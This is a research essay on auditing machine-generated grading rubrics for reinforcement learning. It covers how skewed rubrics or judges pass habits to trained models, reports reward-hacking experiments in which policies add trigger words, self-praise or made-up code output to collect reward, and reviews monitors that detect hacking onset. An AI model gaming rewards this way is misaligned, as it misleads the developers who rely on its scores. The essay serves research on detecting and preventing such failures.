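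RubricArmor's results show that one model can find real defects in its own rubrics if it works in separate calls and the quality judge can't see the rubric. The benchmark labels came from outside the loop, so the improvement isn't just a model agreeing with itself. But the results don't show how many defects the loop missed. Yang and colleagues read the leveling-off after a few rounds as a sign that the rubrics had become stable, but the attacker may equally have been unable to come up with new attacks. They tried five models as the generator, but each time they used the same model for all the other roles.

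Fu and colleagues' test for resistance to hacking has the same weakness. GPT-4o wrote bad answers to beat the rubrics and then rated how bad the answers were, so a flaw that GPT-4o can't recognize wouldn't show up.

Qin and colleagues found that the measured share of exploited rubrics depends heavily on how the exploits are verified, and they warn against reporting that share without the verification method. A lenient quality judge in a repair loop would likewise leave faulty rubrics unrepaired. If two models disagree about whether a response is bad, a person should look at it.

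Models from different families can share a weakness, so using another family doesn't remove the problem. On the 45 hard tasks in the same study, a generic reward for sounding decisive was exploited 64% of the time, and seven of the rubric generators did worse. Giving the checker a trusted reference or a written statement of what the evidence allows, where one exists, probably helps more than adding a second model.

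### An order of checks and a rule for human review

I would run the checks in this order:

| Check | Run it on | If it finds something |
|---|---|---|
| Format, length, weights and exact duplicates | Every rubric | Fix by script or regenerate |
| Factual criteria with no value or source; "at least N" counts; near-duplicates | Every rubric | Flag the criterion |
| Panel votes and weight signals | Every rubric | Flag the most extreme results within each subject |
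| Stock bad responses; strong and weak models' pass rates | Every rubric if affordable, otherwise flagged and high-stakes ones | Flag the rubric and check the judge's verdicts |
| Attack and repair, with a different model family confirming defects | Flagged and high-stakes rubrics | Keep the old rubric, the bad response and the repair for a reader |

The attack comes last because it takes so many model calls. If the judge scores criteria one at a time, a successful round on a 26-criterion rubric needs about 56 calls, 52 to score the bad response twice and four for the other steps. One such round for each of 130,000 rubrics would take more than seven million calls.

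Before relying on these checks, the developer should test them on its own rubrics. Readers can correct 200 rubrics, which takes about 43 hours at the quick pace if each has 26 criteria. A model can then insert known faults into copies of the corrected rubrics. Running the checks on both versions, unlabeled, gives the catch rate and false-alarm rate that the RIFT experiment does not establish. It helps to insert only one fault per copy, in a single criterion, because heavily damaged rubrics are too easy to detect.

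At this scale, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of 130,000 rubrics are faulty, and the checks catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. They would flag 33,800 rubrics, of which 10,400 are faulty, and miss 2,600 faulty ones. Reading every flagged rubric would take about 2,800 hours at five minutes each. A single flag is therefore not enough reason to have a person review a rubric.

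A workable rule is to send a rubric to a human reader if any of the following is true:

- A bad response still gets a high score after the last repair, or two model families disagree about whether it is bad.
- A repair adds, removes or reweights an essential criterion in a high-stakes subject such as medicine.
- The prompt may call for a refusal, a clarifying question or an admission that the evidence is insufficient, because generated rubrics often fail on these.
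- At least two different kinds of check flag the same criterion.

If this still produces too many disputed criteria, readers should start with those that carry the largest share of the score. They should see the bad response next to the rubric, because judging a concrete failure is much easier than spotting one in a plausible list. If the same fault keeps coming up, the developer should change the generator's instructions and regenerate the set.

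Readers also need a random sample of the rubrics that passed every check, which is the only way to find out what the checks miss. This is especially important for the panel signals, because without clean originals a reviewer has to set thresholds by comparing each rubric with the rest of the set. If most rubrics share a fault, the faulty ones will look normal.

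## How a skewed rubric generator passes its bias to the trained model

A fault that most rubrics share is hard to spot, and it changes the trained model more than the same number of unrelated faults would. When faults are unrelated, one rubric may reward an unnecessary bullet list while another penalizes a useful one, so across thousands of prompts the policy isn't consistently trained toward or away from lists. If the generator tends to reward lists, its rubrics train the policy toward using them, and the effect adds up across prompts.

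As a rough calculation, suppose each of 130,000 rubrics contains one bad criterion that favors either longer or shorter responses, always with equal force. If the direction is random, the criteria mostly cancel out, leaving a typical surplus of about √130,000, or 360, on one side. If all of them favor longer responses, the surplus is 130,000. Even if a consistent bias affects only 1% of the rubrics, it produces a surplus of 1,300, more than three times the typical surplus from random faults in every rubric.

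Faults cancel in this way only for behavior that many prompts share. If only one rubric covers a rare drug and it gives the wrong dose, no other rubric offsets the error. Scattered faults still need fixing where one mistake could hurt someone, but a shared skew is the more likely cause of a change in the model's general habits.

### Where a skew can enter

| Source | How it can tilt many rubrics at once |
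|---|---|
| Generator model | It applies its own idea of a good response to every prompt, or forgets the same thing each time |
| Generator's instructions | One line about length, tone or caution affects every rubric |
| Reference answers | If they share a style or an opinion, the generator can turn it into a requirement |
| Example responses | The criteria cover the failures of the models that wrote the examples and miss other failures |
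| Deliberate tampering | Someone tilts any of the other sources on purpose |

Rubrics can also be skewed by what they leave out. Qin and colleagues gave their generators neutral instructions with no warning about overclaiming, because they think developers rarely include such warnings. If thousands of rubrics have no penalty for overclaiming, a policy that overclaims loses no reward for doing so. Shan and Shao describe an actual case of a different skew, where 90.2% of the rubric weight was on presence-based criteria, which a response can meet just by including something.

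Tampering with a rubric could also bias the trained model. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits which passed benchmark validation could still shift a judge's preferences on other prompts, and that the shift carried into models trained on the judge's labels.

### What one skewed criterion does to an update

In this example, a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine sound and one skewed. The skewed one might reward ending with an offer of further help. The table shows the GRPO advantage of each response in two groups of four, with and without the skewed criterion.

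| Group | Sound criteria met | Skewed criterion | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the skewed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 6 of 9 | met | 0.7 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Tied | 6 of 9 | met | 0.7 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Tied | 6 of 9 | missed | 0.6 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Tied | 6 of 9 | missed | 0.6 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 of 9 | missed | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.41 |
| Mixed | 4 of 9 | met | 0.5 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
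| Mixed | 6 of 9 | met | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 of 9 | missed | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0 |

In the tied group, the responses score equally on every sound criterion, so the whole update comes from the skewed one. In the mixed group, the sound criteria still determine which responses rank highest and lowest. But the third response goes from 0 to +0.45 and the fourth from 0 to −0.45, only because one of them offers further help.

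The effect is larger in the tied group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even a small difference in reward into a full-sized advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division, so the skewed criterion shifts each advantage by 0.05 in both groups. Ties probably become more common as the policy learns to meet the sound criteria reliably, so a skew could matter more late in training under standard GRPO.

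A skewed criterion has no effect if all the responses in a group meet it or none do, as with the essential criterion that every response missed in the pregnancy example. The policy therefore has to show the habit it rewards occasionally before training can reinforce that habit. Once the policy always shows the habit, the criterion stops reinforcing it, but the habit remains unless something else penalizes it.

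### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Most experiments on faulty rewards use problems with exact answers, because researchers then know what the reward should have been. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. For random errors, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

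Here $r^*$ is the correct reward, 0 or 1, and $\tilde r$ is the reward the policy receives. The checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones. If both shares are 10%, a good response gets 0.9 on average and a bad one gets 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but good responses still get a higher average reward.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested random verdict errors on grade-school math with a model of about a billion parameters. With 10% of the verdicts flipped, two training runs ended at 0.91 and 1.06 times the result with an exact checker. The paper attributes this to random errors averaging out over the responses in a group, the groups in a step and the steps in a run. But according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training moves toward the wrong objective if the checker is worse than chance, meaning that its false positive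 and false negative rates add up to more than 1 ($1-\rho^+-\rho^-<0$).

Random errors can still do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a math benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that noise can also weaken the final policy when training penalizes drift from the starting model.

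Wrong answers that share a source are a harder case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier claims of robustness don't hold for a dataset with real errors. Gupta and Joshi report that using the model's own mistakes as reference answers lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

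Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with systematic ones. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and altered the checker differently in each run. Moderate random noise slowed training but barely changed the final result. For the systematic errors, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text with a made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

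The researchers attribute this difference to the behavior that comes with each word. Responses containing "Certainly" tended to be otherwise sound, while those containing "python" used a bad method to solve the problem. A skewed criterion can likewise reinforce more than its text mentions. If responses that offer further help also tend to be longer and vaguer, rewarding the offer will reinforce length and vagueness too.

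Another of their comparisons is closer to the problem of a shared skew. The checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below it. The researchers then removed half of that range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer errors at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, especially the larger one.

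Adding correct rewards helped only partly. When the researchers used an exact checker on every second step, accuracy no longer collapsed, but in most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If this carries over to rubrics, mixing good rubrics into a skewed set could restore response quality without removing the habit. To remove it, some criterion would have to penalize it.

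### Biases added to a rubric-based reward

Egashira and colleagues name rubric-based rewards as a setting still to be tested. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a test with a system called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against its rubric, giving what they call the clean reward. A second judge looks for one habit and adds a bonus if it finds it:

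$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \, b_{\text{target}}$$

The value of $b_{\text{target}}$ is 1 if the response shows the habit and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers added this bonus to the judge's reward and left the rubrics unchanged. GRPO uses only the total reward, so the bonus has the same effect as adding the same criterion to every rubric. The bonus is large for a single criterion, since a perfect clean score is 1.

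The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical conversations from HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct. They ran four experiments on each dataset, rewarding particular words in one, a fixed layout in another, and warm closing phrases and self-praise in the other two. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the step at which the total reward had clearly separated from the clean reward and the rewarded habit had become common among top-scoring responses. Because this step depends on the thresholds chosen, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

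| Dataset and rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, words such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

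The odds ratio measures how strongly a habit was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a response with a clean score above 0.5 shows the habit, divided by the same odds for the other responses. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the habit was more common in worse responses. Habits with higher ratios generally took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training already reinforces habits that often accompany good answers, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus.

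Six runs is a small sample, and further runs with other bonus sizes fit this pattern less well. The three-part layout took hold at step 262 in a run with an odds ratio of 0.95, while the HealthBench words took hold earlier, at step 133, in a run with a lower ratio of 0.79. So overlap with good answers is probably only part of the explanation.

In the same runs, a smaller bonus delayed the favored words but did not prevent them. They took hold on HealthBench at step 70 with $\alpha$ at 1.0, step 91 at 0.5 and step 133 at 0.3. However, one criterion out of ten is worth only 0.1, which is less than any bonus tested in these runs.

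The policy never learned two habits: warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think it produced them too rarely to learn from the bonus. This fits the GRPO arithmetic, in which a criterion that no response meets has no effect. But longer training or a different starting policy might have changed the result.

The hacking also made the policies worse at the task. These are their scores after training on HealthBench, including scores on the more general Arena-Hard.

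| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for favored words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for warm closings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Self-praise did the most harm, leaving the policy 11.3 points below the one trained without a bonus and 6.7 points below the untrained model. The other two biases removed much of the gain from training, but the scores still improved modestly. In those two cases, a developer who compared only the scores before and after training might have missed the problem.

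Arena-Hard scores barely reflected the favored words or warm closings. After training on VerInstruct, the policy with the self-praise bonus even scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a bonus (10.5 against 8.5), though it scored lower on IFBench, a strict test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard favors some of the same habits. A good score from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a rubric set has no skew.

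### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset from information a developer would normally have: the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores at each step. The agent couldn't see the clean reward or the bonus. It could read samples from any step, run its own calculations and keep track of possible explanations.

The best version used Qwen3.5-plus and cost about five cents per run. In five of the six runs with hacking, its estimate of when the hacking began was 4 to 16 steps from the reference. Its estimate for the three-part layout was 82 steps late, but that pattern developed slowly and the estimate was still inside the reference range. General coding agents also detected the hacking in all six runs but were less precise about when it began. One based on Claude Opus placed the layout's onset 180 steps too early. Simple monitors that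 read three responses at each of 16 steps raised no alarm in half of the runs.

The successful searches first compared responses from early, middle and late in training, then focused on the period when the suspected habit was increasing. In a failed search, an earlier version of the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps. It recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

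The agent was less reliable at describing the habit. It described the warm closings as "meta-commentary padding" and the medical word bias as padding for length, though it did cite the phrase "feel free" in the second case. Someone should read the responses before changing any rubrics on its advice. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A developer should try the agent on some normal runs first.

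### Creature words in ChatGPT

A similar problem occurred in commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the resulting check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the model's release, but these increases didn't look alarming at the time.

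The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to any one of those scores, because one mention of a goblin in a playful answer is harmless.

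The habit spread beyond the responses that were rewarded. Training used this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example responses used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model learns a habit from the reward, the developer reuses its responses as training examples, and the next model shows the habit even more. A skewed set of rubrics may therefore affect responses outside the subject or personality it was used for.

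OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether it was a per-prompt rubric, a learned reward model or something else. The case shows that a consistent bias in a reward can spread through a widely used model and into its successor, but not that a rubric generator caused the bias.

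### Judges that favor their own answers

The judge can add a skew even if the rubrics are sound. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and each other's responses. They started with criteria that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, so they knew the right verdicts. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the response.

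The size of the bias varied. On instruction following, it was statistically clear for only two judges. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but it was right about 97% of the time overall, so the ratio reflects few errors. On HealthBench, where the right verdicts are less certain, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, though several judges scored their own responses more harshly than others'. Criteria that penalize a response were more affected than positive ones, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals were also more affected.

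Giving judges a rubric may do little to reduce their bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same eight medical answers without being told who had written them. When they used a rubric, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than other judges placed them, compared with 1.26 positions without a rubric. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

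These results matter less for GRPO than they seem to, because all the responses in a group come from the same policy, and if the judge is equally lenient toward all of them, the leniency cancels out. But if the judge is most lenient toward the responses that sound most like its own, training would move the policy toward the judge's style. The two studies compared answers from different models, so they don't show how large this effect is. When a developer uses DPO on pairs written by different models, self-preference can directly determine which response the policy learns from.

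### Traits that pass through labels and scores

A judge can also give the trained model a preference that has nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers. The judge was a copy of that model instructed to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers marked as preferred the list whose probability under the judge rose most when those instructions were added. They then trained the neutral model on these choices with supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

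The trained model became more likely to name that animal as its favorite, even though no animal appeared in the lists. Reversing the labels made the model less likely to name it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and the researchers struggled to get consistent results across animals. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the same idea with GRPO. Two small models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that favored one animal scored each list based on the probability it assigned to that list. For comparison, the researchers repeated each run with a judge that favored a different animal. They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed an initial check, and 17 showed a statistically established transfer of the preference.

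To test whether the judge's preference was the cause, they took two of the combinations and removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The policies still changed about as much overall, but the preference no longer transferred to them.

The effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the names in the models' sampled answers shifted in only two combinations. In a separate set of 12 combinations, judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive also affected some of the trained models, but any shift in how the models chose to describe themselves was at most one percentage point.

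Kim and Choi didn't detect transfer in any combination with judges from the other model family. They didn't detect it with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges either, including one from the policy's own family. They could have missed a small effect, but the combined results were clearly weaker than with a copy of the policy as judge. They think a copy happens to give higher scores to the same lists that shift the policy's preference, while another model gives higher scores to different lists.

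Both experiments used the judge's probabilities, which carry much finer information than yes/no verdicts on written criteria, so I don't expect this channel to be a large problem in ordinary rubric training. If it does occur, reviewers could not find it by reading the rubrics, because the preference isn't in the text. Using a judge from a different model family than the policy seems a sensible precaution against both this and self-preference.

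### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared a policy trained on per-prompt rubrics from a deliberately skewed generator with one trained on normal rubrics for the same prompts. The argument that a generator passes on its bias therefore rests on the GRPO arithmetic and on experiments with other faulty rewards. Most of those experiments used small models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

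The closest cited evidence comes from an experiment that altered the rubrics. Reversing them cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving them incomplete did much less damage. But a real skew would leave most of the criteria sound, so neither result shows how much harm a single recurring bad criterion would do.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether the generator's bias reaches the trained model. A developer could generate two sets of rubrics for the same prompts, one with the usual instructions and one with an added instruction to reward a harmless, easily counted habit, such as offering further help. The developer could then train a small policy on each set and compare how often the habit appears, including on prompts from subjects that neither set covers. Repeating this with the habit in 1%, 10% and 50% of the rubrics would show how small a skew reviewers need to be able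 to detect.

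## Drawing an audit sample and testing for a shared skew

An *audit sample* is a set of rubrics that people read to draw conclusions about the rest. The smallest skew reviewers can detect depends on the sample's size and how they choose it. A few hundred random rubrics are enough to measure common faults, but reviewers can easily miss faults confined to one topic unless they sample that topic separately. If thousands of rubrics share a mild skew, a careful reader may approve every one of them, so detecting it takes counts and comparisons across the whole set.

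### Steps of an audit

Factories inspect samples when checking everything would take too long or cost too much. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes how the military sampled bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), applies to maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

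For a rubric set, the steps could be:

1. Define the fault as a question that a reader can answer yes or no.
2. Choose what to count, whole rubrics or single criteria.
3. Divide the set into groups by topic, prompt source and generator version.
4. Draw rubrics at random within each group, and record the random seed so that others can repeat the draw.
5. Remove anything that tells the reader which generator wrote the rubric or what the machine checks found.
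6. Have two people read at least part of the sample separately.
7. Before anyone starts reading, write down which results will stop training.

The definition matters because reviewers rarely agree on vague ratings. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026), two people rated exam questions written by language models. Agreement between their 1-to-5 ratings of ambiguity was −0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *BenchBench* attributes this to differences in how the raters used the scale and to most ratings being near the top, and relies instead on a yes/no question about whether an item had a fatal flaw. For rubrics, a workable question is "Could a response that fails the user's main request outscore one that meets it?" Reviewers can then record which of the nine RIFT faults is responsible.

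Counting criteria makes a sample look larger than it is. Three hundred rubrics with 26 criteria each contain 7,800 criteria, but criteria from the same rubric tend to share faults. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to only about 2,200 independent criteria, which is 7,800/(1 + 25 × 0.1). Counting faulty rubrics is simpler.

The last step prevents a developer from repeating the audit until it passes. Suppose 1% of the rubrics are faulty and the audit has a 5% chance of finding none of them. A developer who regenerates the set after each failure without improving it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

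### How many rubrics to read

If a share $p$ of the rubrics is faulty, one rubric drawn at random is sound with probability $1-p$, and $n$ rubrics are all sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty rubric, the sample must make that probability 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This assumes that reviewers recognize every faulty rubric they read. If they recognize only a share $s$, called their *sensitivity*, then $sp$ replaces $p$ in the formula.

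| Fault rate | Faulty rubrics in 130,000 | Sample if reviewers notice every fault | Sample if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,300 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 130 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The size of the whole set hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A set of a million rubrics with a 1% fault rate also needs a sample of 299.

If 1% or more of the rubrics were faulty, reviewers would find no faults in a sample of 299 at most 5% of the time. Even after such a result, the full set could therefore contain as many as 1,300 faulty rubrics. When a sample of $n$ rubrics shows no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about $3/n$, or $3/(sn)$ for reviewers with sensitivity $s$. The limit covers only faults that fit the definition used in the review, so a reviewer looking for wrong facts learns little about missing criteria.

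A small audit can easily find no flaws even when some exist. In the audit by Zheng and colleagues, the reviewers found no fatal flaws in 22 questions written by one of the models, Doubao. With a sample that small, the upper limit on the rate of fatal flaws is still 13%, which is close to the 12.6% of Doubao's questions that automatic filtering had excluded from the final benchmark.

To estimate how common a fault is, rather than just find one, reviewers need the margin of error, roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,000 rubrics from *OpenRubrics* into a fixed format, then checked 50 by hand. Three had lost part of the original's intent because GPT-4o had dropped requirements. That is 6% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for all 3,000 is about 2% to 16%,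 or roughly 60 to 490 rubrics.

### Deciding whether to accept the set

NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes a plan by two numbers, the sample size $n$ and the largest number of faulty items allowed in the sample, $c$. It distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad batch from the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. For rubrics, the first error lets a faulty set into training, and the second discards a usable one.

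Allowing no faults requires the smallest sample but rejects many good sets. This table gives the chance that a set passes, assuming that reviewers notice every fault.

| Rubrics read | Faulty rubrics allowed | Set with 1% faulty | Set with 0.5% faulty | Set with 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect equally well against a set with 1% faulty rubrics. But with the smallest sample, a set with only 0.1% faulty rubrics fails about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects this may be tempted to explain away the fault the reviewers found, and reading twice as many rubrics makes it easier to stick to the rule.

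In a double sampling plan, reviewers read a second sample only if the result of the first is unclear. This suits rubrics well, because most topics will probably need only the first sample.

### Faults concentrated in one topic

Suppose 500 of the 130,000 rubrics are skewed, all within one topic that has 2,000 prompts. That is 0.38% of all the rubrics but 25% of those in the topic. The table shows how often reviewers would miss every skewed rubric if they read 300 rubrics from the whole set or 20 from that topic.

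| Sample | Reviewers notice every skewed rubric | Reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the whole set | 31% | 56% |
| 20 from the topic | 0.3% | 7% |

Half-attentive reviewers who read 20 rubrics from the topic have a $(1 - 0.5 \times 0.25)^{20}$, or 7%, chance of missing the skew. Perfectly attentive reviewers would have to read about 1,500 rubrics sampled at random from the whole set to have only a 0.3% chance of missing it.

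Grouping also makes a skew easier to recognize, because a reader who finds only one odd rubric will probably record it as an isolated mistake. Even if reviewers notice every skewed rubric, they will find two or more in only 32% of samples of 300 drawn from the whole set, compared with 98% of samples of 20 drawn from the topic.

Nobody knows in advance which topic has the problem, so reviewers have to sample from every topic, a method called *stratified sampling*. With 65 topics of 2,000 prompts each, drawing 20 prompts from each topic means reading 1,300 rubrics.

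Besides dividing the set by topic, reviewers should sample each prompt source and generator version separately, since either can skew many rubrics at once. ISO's standard for inspecting factory products covers one producer using one process, and inspectors should apply it separately to each process. A developer who changed the generator halfway through has likewise used two processes, even if all the rubrics are in one file.

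This approach can miss a skew that affects a group of prompts nobody thought to sample separately. Suppose 50 skewed rubrics are among 200 prompts that mention a particular company, scattered across all the topics. A stratified sample of 1,300 would include none of the 50 about 61% of the time. If reviewers notice only half of the skewed rubrics they read, they would miss the skew about 78% of the time. A sample of 20 from the 200 prompts would almost certainly include some skewed rubrics, but drawing it requires someone to think of grouping prompts by company. Searching the prompts for names, languages, countries and professions takes little effort and can suggest extra groups.

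Equal draws from each topic are good for finding concentrated faults, but they can make an overall estimate worse. If the topics differ in size, the reviewer should multiply each topic's fault rate by its share of the whole set and add the results:

$$\hat p = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat p_j$$

Here topic $j$ has $N_j$ of the $N$ rubrics, and $\hat p_j$ is the fault rate in its sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for equal draws from each group and 2.46 for draws in proportion to group size. The equal draws put too many checks into small groups. A practical compromise is to draw proportionally but check at least 20 rubrics from every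 topic.

### How much reviewers miss

Two reviewers can agree almost all the time and still be poor at finding faults. Zheng and colleagues report 97.3% agreement on whether each of 146 questions had a fatal flaw. Most of that agreement came from the 141 questions that neither reviewer flagged. Both reviewers flagged one of the other five, and they disagreed on the remaining four.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement is 4/146, or 2.74%. If the same number of flags had been placed at random, the disagreement would have been about 4.04%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.74/4.04, or 0.32, which is low. Readers should be suspicious of an audit report that gives only raw agreement, especially when faults are rare.

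The overlap between reviewers can also be used to roughly estimate how many faults both missed. If one finds $a$ faults, the other finds $b$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is $ab/m$. If each reviewer in this audit flagged three questions, the estimate would be 3 × 3/1, or nine flawed questions, four more than the five they found. With an overlap of one, that estimate is very uncertain. It is also probably too low in most audits, because reviewers often miss the same subtle faults.

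Planting known faults measures sensitivity more directly. If reviewers catch 60 of 120 planted faults, their sensitivity is about 50%, plus or minus nine percentage points. The planted faults should be as subtle as real ones.

Having two people read all the same rubrics is an inefficient way to find more faults. If each independently notices half the faults, together they notice 75% of those in the rubrics they share. In the example with 500 skewed rubrics, two people who read the same 300 random rubrics have a 42% chance of noticing none of the skewed ones. If they read separate sets of 300, that chance falls to 32% for the same number of hours. Second readings are still necessary to measure agreement and settle doubtful cases, but only for a subset of the rubrics.

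*Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) is a useful model for a larger audit. The researchers used a language model to find papers about decision trees, a common type of prediction model, and to identify which of the papers' input variables privacy laws cover. They sampled 1,000 of the 19,405 records, with each of the two source databases represented in proportion to its share, which gives a margin of error of at most 3.02 percentage points for the whole collection. One reviewer checked the sample without seeing the model's answers. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell how often that person was wrong.

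Their process had five steps, and the model's accuracy at each was between 76% and 94%. The model had labeled 2,329 pairs of a variable and a law as regulated with high confidence. Multiplying the five accuracies gives 41.5%, so they reduced that count to 967. A rubric pipeline that drafts, merges and rewrites criteria could accumulate errors in the same way.

The audit also had much less evidence about the later steps. The published weights imply that only about 25 of the 1,000 sampled records passed the model's check for valid variables. The reviewer agreed with the model on about 19 of those (76%), with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 89%. An audit of 1,000 rubrics has the same problem if it reports separate fault rates for subjects with few rubrics in the sample.

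### Combining people with a model reviewer

A model can check every rubric, and people can then measure its errors on a sample. Suppose the model flags a share $q$ of the rubrics, including a share $s$ of the faulty ones and a share $\alpha$ of the sound ones. The estimated fault rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

The machine checks in an earlier example caught 80% of faulty rubrics and wrongly flagged 20% of sound ones. If they flag 26% of the set, the estimated share of faulty rubrics is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 10%.

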